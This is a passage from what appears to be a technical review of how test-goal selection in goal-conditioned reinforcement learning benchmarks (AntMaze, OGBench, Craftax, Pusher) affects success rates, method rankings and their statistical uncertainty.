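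- Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, excludes only pairs in which the start and the goal are the same square.
- Garg and colleagues, in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, place even the nearest of the 30 goals just outside the success radius of the cube's starting position.
- *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) requires at least 3 cells between start and goal, in mazes made from about half the squares of a 4-by-4 grid.
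- *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) uses 20 fixed pairs per maze that are at least 20 cells apart along the shortest path.

Such a cut-off can change the score as much as a change of method. The ant that reaches only the first four HIRO cells scores 57% when all seven are equally likely, but 25% if the goals have to be at least three cells from the start. The lower figure is a better measure of long journeys, but it is not more correct overall, because it no longer shows whether the ant can stop at a nearby goal when told to. Reporting success separately by distance would keep both kinds of information.

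The most complete remedy is to publish the success map. Florensa and colleagues did this by colouring each grid cell according to how often the agent reached its centre. Their maps of a maze with several branching paths show coverage rising from 1.4% to 53%, 78% and 98%, so readers can see which corridors the agent had learned at each stage.

Dash's experiments show why it is worth drawing test goals from the whole environment, even a very simple one. The agent moves on an open 8-by-8 grid, where Dash could test all 4,032 pairs of distinct start and goal cells. Over 20 training runs with the same settings, the average success rate was 44%, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 67%. An average of 44% could mean that the agent reaches every goal from some starts, or that it reaches some goals from almost everywhere and others from almost nowhere.

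To tell these apart, Dash counted the squares next to each goal from which the trained policy would step onto the goal. If there are none, the agent can't reach the goal from any start. Dash classed a goal as likely to fail if the policy would step onto it from at most half of the neighbouring squares. This rule identified 93% of the goals with low success, and 92% of the goals it identified did have low success. Many of the failures therefore belonged to particular goals, which a map can show but an overall average can't. The rule missed some goals that the policy would step onto from most neighbouring squares, because the agent got stuck on the way from distant starts.

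A rough map doesn't have to take more episodes than current tests. The OGBench protocol runs 250 episodes on five pairs at each evaluation, which would be enough for ten attempts at each of the 25 goals in Garg and colleagues' ant maze. The standard error of the success rate could then be as high as 16 percentage points for a single goal, but it would be at most about 3 for the average over all 25. Ten attempts per goal would also make it easy to notice if the policy failed every time in one corner.

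### Wide tests and held-out goals

A test can cover the whole maze without including any goals that are new to the agent. In Garg and colleagues' ant maze, each episode's goal is sampled uniformly from the same 25 goals, with no noise in the start or goal, so the agent practises on every goal that later appears in the test. This is reasonable for comparing how quickly agents learn to reach places all over the maze, which is their purpose, but it gives no evidence about goals that were absent from training.

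Test goals drawn at fresh coordinates can still be very close to positions in the training data. A dataset with a million recorded positions, spread evenly over the HIRO maze's 448 square units of open floor, would have more than 2,000 positions in every square unit. A random test goal would almost certainly have new coordinates, but it would be well within the success radius of many recorded positions. To hold goals out, the tester has to remove something larger from training, such as a region of the maze or the entire layout. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* holds out entire layouts, training on five and drawing its random test goals in different ones.

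## The same methods scored on narrow and wide goal sets

Researchers mostly use test scores to compare methods, so the choice of test goals matters most when it changes which method scores higher. Several groups have scored the same methods on narrow and wide goal sets. In each comparison below, at least two methods switched order in the ranking, but the test goals were not always the reason.

### When a ranking can change

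The gap between two policies, A and B, is a weighted sum of their differences at single goals:

$$J(\pi_A) - J(\pi_B) = \sum_{g} p_{\text{test}}(g)\,\big[S(\pi_A, g) - S(\pi_B, g)\big].$$

The tester controls only the weights $p_{\text{test}}(g)$. If A does at least as well as B at every goal, no choice of weights can put B ahead. If each is better at some goals, their success maps cross, and the tester can put either one first, for example by testing only on a goal where that one is better.

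Suppose that in the HIRO maze, with its corridor of seven cells, policy A is good at nearby goals and policy B is steadier over long distances:

| Test goals | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| first four cells | 95% | 70% |
| last three cells | 40% | 60% |
| all seven cells, equally often | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| cells at least three from the start | 53.8% | 62.5% |
| last cell only | 40% | 60% |

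A scores higher on the whole-environment test, and B scores higher on the fixed-region test. B also scores higher if the tester draws goals from the whole corridor except the nearest three cells. If a share $w$ of the test goals lies in the last three cells, A's lead is $25(1-w) - 20w = 25 - 45w$ percentage points, which reaches zero at $w = 5/9$. The uniform test has $w = 3/7$, not far below the value at which the ranking flips.

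Rankings can also flip by chance. A's true lead on the uniform test is 5.7 points, but with 100 random goals for each policy, the measured lead has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so B would score higher than A in roughly one test in five. Differences between training runs add more noise. A reader has to check that the gaps are larger than the noise before attributing a change in ranking to the goals.

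*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* defines an optimal policy as one that does as well as any policy could for every goal from every state, and notes that such a policy also maximises the average over goals. This holds for any test goal distribution, because the weights in the average are never negative. But a policy that is optimal on a particular test can still fail at every goal the test leaves out. For example, the goal-blind ant that always walks to $(0,16)$ is optimal on the HIRO test.

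Whether a policy is optimal for every goal also depends on what counts as success. The same paper compares three common rules: rewarding the agent for every visit to the goal, requiring it to be at the goal at one exact time, and requiring it to arrive before a deadline. It proves that the best policies under these rules can differ even in the same environment. In its example, an agent can cross a river by trying a quick jump that seldom works or by taking a slower, safer bridge. The better choice depends on the rule and the time allowed, so the ranking of two methods could reverse even with the same goals.

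Trained policies are rarely optimal at every goal in a long maze. A single neural network usually has to handle all the goals, and two training methods can easily leave it weak at different ones, so it should be common for each method to beat the other on some goals.

### One corner or the whole maze

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two tests in AntMaze, for a method called DAWOG (dual-advantage weighted offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning). DAWOG imitates the actions in a dataset but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, meaning those that led towards the goal better than the recorded behaviour usually did. In a long maze, the dataset contains many conflicting ways to reach the same goal, and this weight alone may not be enough to settle on one. DAWOG therefore divides the states into regions by estimated value and adds a second weight that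 favours actions likely to lead into a region that is easier to reach than the final goal.

They trained DAWOG and five other methods on the D4RL ant datasets:

- GCSL imitates the recorded actions after hindsight relabelling, without weighting them by quality.
- WGCSL is a weighted version of GCSL.
- GEAW weights actions by their advantage, like DAWOG, but lacks the second weight.
- CRL is contrastive reinforcement learning, the approach that Liu and colleagues used with a single hard goal.
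- g-CQL is a goal-conditioned form of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that do not appear in the data.

One test used D4RL's usual goal area in the corner of the maze, and the other drew goals uniformly from the maze. All the methods learned offline, so changing the test goals did not change their training data.

DAWOG had the highest score on both tests, which supports the main claim of Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Machine Learning* that the method outperforms its competitors. The ranking of the other methods depended heavily on the test. In the 2023 preprint's results with the medium-play data, CRL scored 71.5 on the corner test, the best of the five baselines, and 26.6 on the uniform test, the worst of the five.

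Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of methods in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. For the five baselines on medium-play it is 0, because five of the ten pairs kept their order and five reversed it. Most of the disagreement between the tests involves CRL, whose order is reversed with each of the other four baselines. Without CRL, only one of the six remaining pairs is reversed and tau rises to 0.67.

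Wang and colleagues do not state how many training runs these scores average. A small change of order among the other four methods could be noise, but CRL's fall of 45 points is too large to dismiss as noise. Distance can't explain the fall either. The corner is among the farthest goals, so if CRL simply got worse with distance, it would have averaged higher over the whole maze than in the corner. Even if the corner made up a twentieth of the floor, CRL's average over the rest would be only about 24%.

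In the large maze, however, GEAW, GCSL, WGCSL and g-CQL scored higher on uniform goals than on corner goals. With the large-play data, GEAW rose from 20.4 on the corner test to 41.2 on the uniform test. Nearby goals probably account for much of the rise. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write in the preprint that all methods do worse when the goals are uniform. They may have been thinking of the medium maze, where CRL's score falls sharply, but the claim is wrong for four of their five baselines in the large maze.

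GEAW is the baseline without DAWOG's second weight, so its rise matters for judging that weight. If DAWOG's score on large-play fell with uniform goals, as the text says, its lead over GEAW shrank by more than 20 points. DAWOG would still come first, but the second weight would look much less valuable for reaching goals in general than for reaching one distant corner.

### Holding the training goals fixed

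*How to Solve Contextual Goal-Oriented Problems with Offline Datasets?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests the same methods on four sets of goals in the D4RL mazes. The agent receives a context instead of an exact goal. In the paper's example, a truck operator is told to deliver goods to a warehouse in the Bay Area, and any reachable warehouse would do. The agent learns from one dataset of trajectories without rewards and another of contexts paired with examples of states that satisfy them.

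The CODA method joins the two datasets by adding an extra action. At each example goal, it adds an imaginary step in which the agent takes this action, receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every real step in the trajectories gets a reward of 0. An ordinary offline algorithm can then work backwards from the imaginary rewards to learn which real actions lead towards them.

Fan and colleagues compared CODA with two main alternatives. PDS, named after the earlier method it uses, learns a cautious estimate of the reward from the example goals and labels the trajectories with it. Goal prediction uses a generative model to predict a suitable goal for the context, then gives that goal to a goal-conditioned policy. All three build on implicit Q-learning with the same settings.

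The table gives average success rates over the two medium-maze and two large-maze datasets, which all four tests share:

| Test | CODA | PDS | Goal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| original AntMaze, one small goal area | 64.3% | 39.8% | 24.5% |
| Four Rooms, context is a room number | 75.0% | 30.6% | 52.4% |
| Random Cells, contexts as in training | 66.8% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Random Cells, contexts far from the start | 64.7% | 49.9% | 58.3% |

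CODA comes first in every row. PDS leads goal prediction by about 15 points in the original maze and trails it by about 22 in Four Rooms. Fan and colleagues changed the contexts and example goals used in training as well as the test goals, so this reversal is not clear evidence that widening a test can change a ranking. In the original maze, all the examples came from one small area. They suggest that goal prediction did badly there because it had too few examples to learn from. If so, the poor score came from the narrow training set, and testing the same policy on other goals would not have raised it.

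Fan and colleagues describe the original maze as approximately a single task, so a policy that ignored its context could do well there. Even methods with badly labelled rewards did fairly well in the smallest maze. One simple reward-prediction method scored 72.8% on umaze-diverse, the same as CODA and well above PDS at 50.6%. The same method scored 0.5% on medium-play, where PDS scored 66.8%. Fan and colleagues then left the smallest maze out of their other tests.

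Only the last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the test goals. In both, the training contexts are random positions outside the walls, and success means reaching the area around the given position. Goal prediction and PDS are practically tied when the test contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts, but goal prediction leads by about 8 points when they come from an area far from the start.

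The changes are larger on individual datasets. On medium-play, goal prediction scores below CODA with ordinary contexts (66.7% vs. 76.8%) but above it with distant ones (70.5% vs. 67.9%). On large-diverse, PDS drops from first of the three methods to last. With ordinary contexts, PDS scores 58.3%, CODA 54.7% and goal prediction 44.2%; with distant ones, PDS scores 44.1%, CODA 58.0% and goal prediction 55.4%.

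These changes are weak evidence, because the individual scores are uncertain. Suppose the ± figures that Fan and colleagues give with each score are standard errors. On medium-play, goal prediction's lead over CODA on distant contexts is 2.6 points, with a standard error of 8.4. The average gap between PDS and goal prediction changes by about 8 points, with a standard error of 9. The swap on large-diverse is the most convincing, since the gap between PDS and goal prediction moves by 25 points, but that is only about one and a half standard errors. It is also the largest of several changes, so it is likely to look impressive by chance.

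Distant contexts were not clearly harder either. CODA's average fell by only 2 points, and goal prediction's rose slightly, mostly because it gained 11 points on large-diverse. Choosing distant goals may therefore not make a test harder.

### When the training goals change as well

In online training, the agent usually practises on goals from the test distribution, so changing the test goals also changes the policy it learns. Two comparisons from 2026 show how large this effect can be.

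In the video game Craftax, a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters in a newly generated world. Matthews and colleagues turned it into two goal-conditioned benchmarks, one using the full game, with 512 goals, and one using a much simpler version, Craftax-Classic, with 136. They built these benchmarks to test LEO (Learning Everything all at Once), a network that outputs a separate set of value estimates for every goal. After each step, LEO updates its estimates for all the goals, whereas PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns only about the goal the agent was told to pursue.

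Matthews and colleagues trained each method five times in each of two games, a simple one with 136 goals and the full one with 512. PPO had a higher average success rate than LEO in the simple game, but LEO was well ahead in the full one. A second baseline, which combines LEO's base algorithm with hindsight relabelling, also beat LEO in the simple game and lost to it in the full one. Dual LEO, which uses a LEO network to help train an ordinary goal-conditioned one, did best in both.

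The larger set adds harder goals, but some goals that appear in both sets were also reached less often in the full game. Dual LEO without PPO collected coal in 98% of attempts in the simple game and 57% in the full game. It got next to a zombie in about 99% of attempts in the simple game and about two-thirds in the full game. The game, the training goals and the test goals all changed together, so the reversal between PPO and LEO doesn't isolate the effect of the test goals.

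To separate some of these factors, Matthews and colleagues trained agents in the full game on random subsets of its goals. PPO's average success fell steadily as the subsets grew, while LEO's levelled off beyond about 150 goals. Since the subsets were random, the goals in a large one should be about as hard on average as those in a small one. PPO's decline therefore comes from having more goals to learn with the same amount of experience, not from harder goals.

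The average over a list of goals also depends on how its designers wrote the list. In the full game, 27 of the 512 goals are to hold a certain amount of coal, from a single piece up to between 95 and 99, and Dual LEO's success rate was 0% on 23 of them. Standing next to a tree counts as four goals, one for each side, and Dual LEO's success rate was at least 99% on all four. If the designers had used wider bands for coal or had not distinguished the sides of a tree, every method's average would have changed, and so could the ranking of methods with different strengths.

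In the second comparison, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, and a designer can change the task by changing the area the targets come from. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses three such areas. PusherEasy draws targets from a box of 0.3 by 0.4 units close to where the cylinder starts. PusherHard uses a square with sides of 1 unit that contains the easy box. PusherHard Far uses only a strip 0.35 units wide along one side of that square. The strip doesn't overlap the easy box, and together they cover 47% of the square.

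The paper compares contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) with two modified versions. SSGC sends the arm's cylinder towards places it has already been while collecting experience. DCP does the same, but also gives the policy its target as a direction and distance in a space the algorithm has learned. Each score below is the percentage of episodes in which the cylinder reached the target at least once, averaged over five training runs, with the half-width of a 95% confidence interval:

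| Target area | Training steps | CRL | SSGC | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PusherEasy | 50 million | 4.4 ± 4.1 | 34.1 ± 38.5 | 55.4 ± 9.6 |
| PusherHard | 50 million | 2.0 ± 2.5 | 8.4 ± 14.8 | 37.2 ± 11.7 |
| PusherHard | 100 million | 28.8 ± 32.4 | 27.8 ± 30.7 | 47.7 ± 5.8 |
| PusherHard Far | 50 million | 12.5 ± 24.0 | 9.0 ± 15.1 | 47.4 ± 5.7 |

DCP leads by a wide margin in every row. SSGC beats CRL on the easy targets, but CRL is slightly ahead on the far ones. On PusherHard, their order changes with training length even though the targets are the same, with SSGC ahead after 50 million steps and CRL ahead after 100 million.

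The intervals are far too wide to show which of the two methods is better on the harder targets. On PusherHard Far, CRL's five runs scored 7.0%, 1.2%, 7.8%, 46.5% and 0%. Without the 46.5% run, the average would be 4.0%, well below SSGC's. The ranking doesn't swap on the paper's other performance measure, the number of steps the cylinder spends near the target. SSGC is ahead of CRL in all three areas at the end of training, although by less than one step out of 1,000 on the far targets.

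If these scores came from a single CRL policy tested on different targets, they would have to fit together. The easy box covers 12% of the large square and the far strip covers 35%, so a policy that scored 4.4% in one and 12.5% in the other would score at least

$$0.12 \times 4.4\% + 0.35 \times 12.5\% \approx 4.9\%$$

on the whole square, even if it failed everywhere else. After 50 million steps, CRL scored only 2.0% there. The mismatch is not proof that the different training targets produced policies with different abilities, because leaving out the one successful run lowers the minimum to 1.9%. But it does show why readers shouldn't treat the scores as three samples of one success map.

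### Known and suspected causes

Matthews and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same stream of data, the LEO network and the ordinary goal-conditioned network in Dual LEO. After 50 million steps in the simple game, they let each network choose the actions by itself and measured its success at all 136 goals. The ordinary network did better at most of the goals with high success rates. LEO often did better at goals the agent was still learning, and only LEO succeeded at the nine goals with the lowest nonzero success rates.

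Here each network does better than the other on some goals, and neither the data nor the training goals can explain the difference. A test made up of those nine goals would rank LEO first, while a test of well-learned goals would usually favour the ordinary network. The experiment covers only one point early in training, and Matthews and colleagues expect the ordinary network to end up with the higher success rate. But separately trained methods show a similar pattern in the full game, where LEO makes progress on many hard goals and often does worse than the baselines on easier ones.

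Matthews and colleagues' explanation for LEO's weakness on easy goals is less certain. They suggest that LEO's estimates for any particular goal are less precise because it has to produce estimates for every goal before the agent selects the ones it needs, whereas an ordinary goal-conditioned network receives the goal as an input and can devote all its computation to it. Dual LEO's better results fit this explanation, but Dual LEO also adds a second network, which could help for other reasons.

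The researchers also isolated the effect of the training goals on one test goal, making a stone pickaxe. They included this goal in every random subset, so the test stayed the same while the other training goals varied. Success at making the pickaxe tended to rise as the subsets grew, even though success at most goals tended to fall. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that additional goals act as stepping stones, because an agent that has learned to collect wood and stone is more likely to discover how to make the pickaxe.

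No one has established why CRL collapsed in the medium ant maze. The ant may have learned to head for the corner whatever goal it was given, which would fit the bias that Clinton and Lieck noticed in their own policy. Alternatively, many of the uniform goals may lie away from the hand-picked routes in the play data. The four other baselines learned from the same data and all scored higher than CRL on the uniform test, so poor coverage would have to hurt CRL more than the others. Mapping where each method succeeds would help to decide between these explanations. CRL should fail even at well-visited places away from the corner if the first is right, whereas its failures should cluster where the data are thin if the problem is coverage.

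When training and test goals change together, the clearest way to separate their effects is to train a policy on each set of goals and test every policy on all the sets. For the three Pusher tasks, this would give nine scores per method instead of three. Comparing scores for the same policy would show the effect of the test targets, and comparing different policies on the same targets would show the effect of training. The extra scores would require no new training, and most of the extra testing could happen in the large square. Of 1,000 random targets there, about 120 would fall in the easy box and 350 in the far strip, so recording each target's position would let a tester calculate all three scores from one set of episodes.

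## Testing on a short list of start and goal pairs

OGBench evaluates every method on the same five start and goal pairs per environment, a compromise between testing on one goal and testing on the whole environment. Testing on a short, fixed list takes little compute and makes results easy to reproduce, but five pairs give limited evidence about performance across a whole maze.

### How the panel works

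On each attempt, the test shifts the pair's start and goal slightly at random. The attempt ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, and the reported score is the average success rate over the five pairs. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual 50 attempts per pair for each separately trained policy. It tests eight policies per dataset, or four if the policies see only images, for a total of 2,000 or 1,000 attempts.

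Choosing the pairs by hand lets designers include tasks that a random draw would almost never produce. In OGBench's largest puzzle, a robot arm presses buttons on a 4-by-6 board, and each press switches the colour of that button and its neighbours. At least one of the test goals takes more than 20 presses. Each of the board's 16.8 million or so colour patterns has exactly one solution without repeated presses, so only about one random goal in 7,000 would need that many.

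### The case against testing on one goal

Park and colleagues compared two methods in the large ant maze to show the danger of testing a goal-conditioned policy on a single goal. GCIQL is a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning. QRL (quasimetric reinforcement learning) estimates the travel distance between states and requires that its estimate for a detour never be shorter than its estimate for the direct route.

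| Training data and test | GCIQL | QRL |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL "diverse" data, one pair | 64% | 37% |
| D4RL "play" data, one pair | 55% | 38% |
| OGBench "navigate" data, five pairs | 34% | 75% |

GCIQL is ahead on the single pair, but QRL is far ahead on the five pairs. Park and colleagues conclude that a single-goal test can mislead, and add that the five pairs separate methods more clearly. Their six methods range from 37% to 87% on the single pair with diverse data, and from 16% to 91% on the five pairs.

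But the training data changed along with the test goals, and Park and colleagues' results show that a change of data alone can reverse a ranking. In the medium ant maze, QRL beats GCIQL by 88% to 71% with the "navigate" data, which come from a controller that walked to random goals. With the "explore" data, which come from random wandering, GCIQL beats QRL by 13% to 1%. The five test pairs are the same in both cases. The advice against single-goal tests is still sound for other reasons, including that a policy that ignores the goal can easily pass them, but the reversal in the large maze doesn't isolate the effect of the test goals. Scoring the policies trained on D4RL data on all five pairs would have done so.

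### Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty

A benchmark can't separate good methods from bad ones if they all fail or all succeed. Park and colleagues therefore adjusted the tasks and datasets until each type of task had at least one version on which the best existing method succeeded 20–30% of the time. They reason that such a score proves a method can learn the task from the data and leaves plenty of room for improvement.

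With five pairs, however, a method can score 20% by always succeeding at one pair and always failing at the other four. Jeon and Lee (2026) found an example in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, which reports results for each pair separately. On a 4-by-5 version of the button puzzle, with a much larger dataset than the standard one, implicit Q-learning (IQL) succeeded every time on the first pair and never on the others. Its success on the first pair shows that the data are sufficient for that goal. Jeon and Lee's own method, DCRL, scored at least 99% on every pair, which shows that the data are sufficient for the other four goals too.

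Because DCRL succeeds, this version of the puzzle can also no longer distinguish it from a better method. Difficulty depends on the methods available when the designers choose the tasks, so a panel with a suitable range of difficulty in 2024 may not have one a few years later.

### Five results behind one average

Jeon and Lee's results for pointmaze-large, where the agent is a point moving through OGBench's large maze, show how much an average can hide. The table gives success rates in percent for six of their thirteen methods, averaged over four training runs:

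| Pair | FBC | DCRL | IVL | IQL | CRL | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 82 | 94 | 92 | 23 | 52 |
| 2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 3 | 76 | 53 | 100 | 76 | 67 | 7 |
| 4 | 79 | 42 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 41 |
| 5 | 87 | 74 | 44 | 0 | 21 | 64 |
| Average | 71 | 50 | 48 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

FBC (flow-matching behaviour cloning) imitates the recorded actions with a generative model that can represent several ways of acting in the same situation. IVL is presumably implicit V-learning, a relative of IQL that estimates the value of states but not of each action. DCRL and TRL (Transitive RL) both estimate the value of a long path by combining the values of shorter ones.

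FBC has the highest average by a wide margin, but IVL does best on the third pair, with a perfect score, and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) does best on the second, where most of the methods never succeed. If the test used only the second pair, CRL would rank first, although its average is near the bottom of this table.

The three methods on the right look interchangeable from their averages, which are almost the same, but their success on individual goals differs greatly. IQL usually reaches the first and third goals and never reaches the others. TRL does best on the fifth and nearly always fails on the third. CRL has some success on every goal.

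### Official tasks and twenty other pairs

*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* scores the same trained agents on the five official start and goal pairs and on 20 random pairs in each of two point mazes. The paper introduces two planners, greedy planning (GP) and potential-ascent planning (PAP), which use the same learned estimate of how likely random wandering is to lead from one place to another within a given time. GP chooses the move that most improves the chance of reaching the goal on any one time scale, while PAP averages the improvement over all the time scales.

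The table compares them with LeWM and DINO-WM, which plan with a learned model of how actions change the world, and with four offline goal-conditioned methods. All of them learned from random exploration, and the scores are percentages:

| Method | Large, official | Large, random | Giant, official | Giant, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 92 | 97 | 76 | 85 |
| PAP | 75 | 92 | 79 | 85 |
| HILP | 49 | 47 | 0 | 18 |
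| QRL | 33 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| LeWM | 10 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| GCIQL | 0 | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| HIQL | 0 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| GP, from images | 91 | 95 | 39 | 78 |
| PAP, from images | 79 | 95 | 53 | 70 |
| DINO-WM, from images | 3 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| LeWM, from images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main conclusion, that GP and PAP do far better than the other methods, holds on both sets of pairs, but some rankings within each group reverse. In the large maze, QRL leads LeWM by 23 points on the official pairs and trails it by 5 on the random ones. In the giant maze, with images as input, PAP leads GP by 14 points on the official pairs and trails it by 8 on the random ones.

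The two tests also allow different amounts of time. An agent gets 1,000 simulator steps for an official pair and 5,000 for a random one. The start and goal in a random pair must be at least 20 cells apart, but official pairs have no such minimum, so the random pairs could have been harder. Yet almost every score that changed was higher on the random pairs, which suggests that the extra time more than made up for any extra distance.

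The extra time probably helped LeWM more than QRL. The paper also reports a score that weights each success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. On the random pairs in the large maze, LeWM's score falls from 45% to 14% with this weighting, so its successful routes were typically about three times as long as necessary. QRL's score falls only from 40% to 34%. An agent that wanders benefits more from a fivefold time limit than one that goes fairly directly, so the change of order between LeWM and QRL may be due to the longer limit rather than the choice of pairs.

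Chance could explain why the lead changes between PAP and GP. With positions as input, the standard deviation of scores on the official pairs in the giant maze across training runs was 14 points for PAP and 8 for GP. If scores vary as much with images, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 9 points, so neither PAP's lead of 14 points nor GP's lead of 8 is convincing.

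A tester could remove the difference in time limits by allowing 5,000 steps for every pair and recording when the agent first reaches the goal. Counting only the arrivals within 1,000 steps would then give the score for the shorter limit without rerunning the agent.

### Why more attempts don't replace more goals

Suppose a tester draws $K$ goals at random from $p_{\text{test}}$ and makes $n$ independent attempts, or rollouts, at each. (Where the start varies too, "goal" here means a start and goal pair.) The average success rate $\hat J$ then has variance

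$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{goal}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{Kn}.$$

The first term comes from the random draw of goals. The variance of the success map $S(\pi, g)$ across goals is $\sigma^2_{\text{goal}}$, and averaging over $K$ goals divides it by $K$. The second term comes from chance in the attempts themselves. The outcome of a single attempt at goal $g$ has variance $S(\pi,g)\,[1-S(\pi,g)]$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ is the average of this variance over the goals. More attempts per goal reduce only the second term.

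IVL's five scores in pointmaze-large were 94, 0, 100, 3 and 44. Their standard deviation is 48 points, so if they came from five random pairs, the standard error of their average would be $48/\sqrt{5} \approx 21$ points. Even unlimited attempts at the same pairs would barely reduce this error. A 95% confidence interval from five values extends 2.8 standard errors in each direction, so here it would run from below 0% to above 100% and include every possible average over the whole maze.

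The attempts add little uncertainty because IVL nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at four of the five pairs. With one attempt per pair, the standard error would be about 24 points, compared with 21 for 50 attempts. The usual 250 attempts would be far more informative if the tester spread them over more goals:

| Random goals | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 21 points |
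| 10 | 25 | 15 points |
| 25 | 10 | 10 points |
| 50 | 5 | 7 points |
| 250 | 1 | 3 points |

For a fixed number of attempts, a tester gets the most precise estimate of the average success rate by using a new goal each time. The tester can also calculate in advance how many goals are needed. Each attempt at a random goal either succeeds or fails, so the variance of its outcome is at most 0.25. With one attempt at each of 100 random goals, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points for any policy, and 625 goals would bring that limit down to 2. Repeated attempts are still useful for measuring the success rate at particular goals, since one attempt isn't enough to tell a rate of 40% from one of 90%.

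Despite the slight randomisation in OGBench, the agent has to make practically the same journey on each of its 50 attempts at a pair, so the attempts don't test 50 different goals. If it has never learned the way through a particular corridor on that journey, it will probably fail all 50.

### Hand-picked pairs are not a random sample

Even the wide interval for IVL assumes that goals were drawn at random from a stated distribution, whereas Park and colleagues chose the OGBench pairs deliberately. If they favoured difficult journeys, the panel average underestimates success across the whole maze, and we can't calculate by how much from the five scores. They may instead have spread the pairs so well that the average is closer to the true value than a random sample's would usually be. The standard error of 21 points is best treated as a warning that any five pairs can establish little when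 a policy's success varies so much between them.

Even the designers have difficulty judging which pairs are typical. OGBench also offers single-goal versions of its tasks, and the default in each environment is the goal that the documentation describes as the most representative of the five. In the point mazes, the default is the first goal. In Jeon and Lee's results for the large maze, FBC, IVL and IQL score 98%, 94% and 92% on that pair, compared with averages of 71%, 48% and 34%.

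The 20 random pairs in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* are a better basis for a standard error, but only for journeys of at least 20 cells. When a method succeeds about 40% of the time, as QRL and LeWM do in the large maze, sampling only 20 pairs can add a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. LeWM's 5-point lead over QRL is therefore weak evidence that it would do better on other long journeys in the same maze.

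These concerns don't apply to someone who cares only about the five official pairs, because the choice of goals then adds no uncertainty. For a policy with IVL's success rates, 50 attempts per pair give a standard error of less than 2 percentage points.

### What seeds and bootstrap intervals cover

Published scores usually come with a measure of uncertainty, but it seldom accounts for the choice of goals. Jeon and Lee report IVL's average as 48 ± 10, where 10 is the standard deviation across four training runs. Each run starts from a different random seed, a number that determines the initial network and the order of the training data. The ± 10 therefore describes how much the score varies between training runs tested on the same five pairs.

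Most of that variation seems to come from the fifth pair, where IVL scores 44 ± 39. A spread that wide means the policy learned the journey well in some runs and hardly at all in others. Because the fifth pair counts for a fifth of the average, it accounts for about 8 of the 10 points. At the first four pairs, scores are mostly similar across runs, which is good evidence that IVL's failures at the second and fourth pairs are not due to bad luck in training. That similarity doesn't show how the method would do on a sixth pair, though.

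Park and colleagues give 95% bootstrap intervals in their summary of the results. A researcher makes such an interval by repeatedly resampling the existing results with replacement and finding the range that contains the middle 95% of the samples' averages. The interval reflects only the variation among the things resampled. Park and colleagues averaged over tasks before averaging over the eight training runs, which suggests that they resampled the runs and kept the goals fixed. If so, a narrow interval means that new training runs would probably score about the same on the same goals.

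Resampling the goals as well would include the variation between them, but it can't add information beyond what the five goals provide. There are only 126 ways to draw five goals from a list of five when repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter. The method also treats the five goals as a random sample, so the objection to hand-picked pairs applies here too.

### Giving every method the same goals

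Testing all methods on the same start and goal pairs makes comparisons more precise, provided that the methods tend to score low on the same pairs. In pointmaze-large, FBC's lead over IVL is 4, 17, −24, 76 and 43 points on the five pairs, an average of 23. If the pairs were a random sample, the standard error of that average would be 17 points. If each method had its own random sample of five pairs, with the same spread of scores, the standard error would be about 26.

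The gain comes from the covariance between the two methods' success rates at the same goal, which enters the variance of their difference with a minus sign:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat J_A - \hat J_B) \approx \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(S_A, S_B)}{K}.$$

The formula leaves out the luck in individual attempts, which is small here. FBC and IVL both do well on the first pair and badly on the second, so their covariance is positive. IQL and TRL do well on such different pairs that their covariance is close to zero, so testing them on the same pairs barely reduces the standard error of their difference, which is about 25 points. Their averages differ by less than one point, but with a standard error that large, one of them could easily be 20 points better over the whole maze.

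Even when both methods are tested on the same goals, FBC's lead over IVL is uncertain. The 95% interval for that lead runs from about −24 to 71 points, so IVL could come first on a different set of five pairs. FBC is clearly better on the official panel, but that doesn't establish that it is better at navigating the maze in general.

### Tuning on a public panel

Park and colleagues tuned an important training setting, which controls how closely the policy imitates the recorded actions, separately for each environment and type of dataset. The OGBench documentation calls this tuning crucial in a new environment. Each dataset comes with a second set of recorded trajectories for validation, but the only test goals built into the benchmark are the same five for everyone. The easiest way to compare settings is therefore to compare their scores on the five goals that will later be used for the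 published result.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten settings are equally good over the whole maze, but each suits some of the five pairs better than others, so their averages over those pairs vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, the best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average. Running more attempts at the same pairs wouldn't correct the error, because the chosen setting really is better at those pairs.

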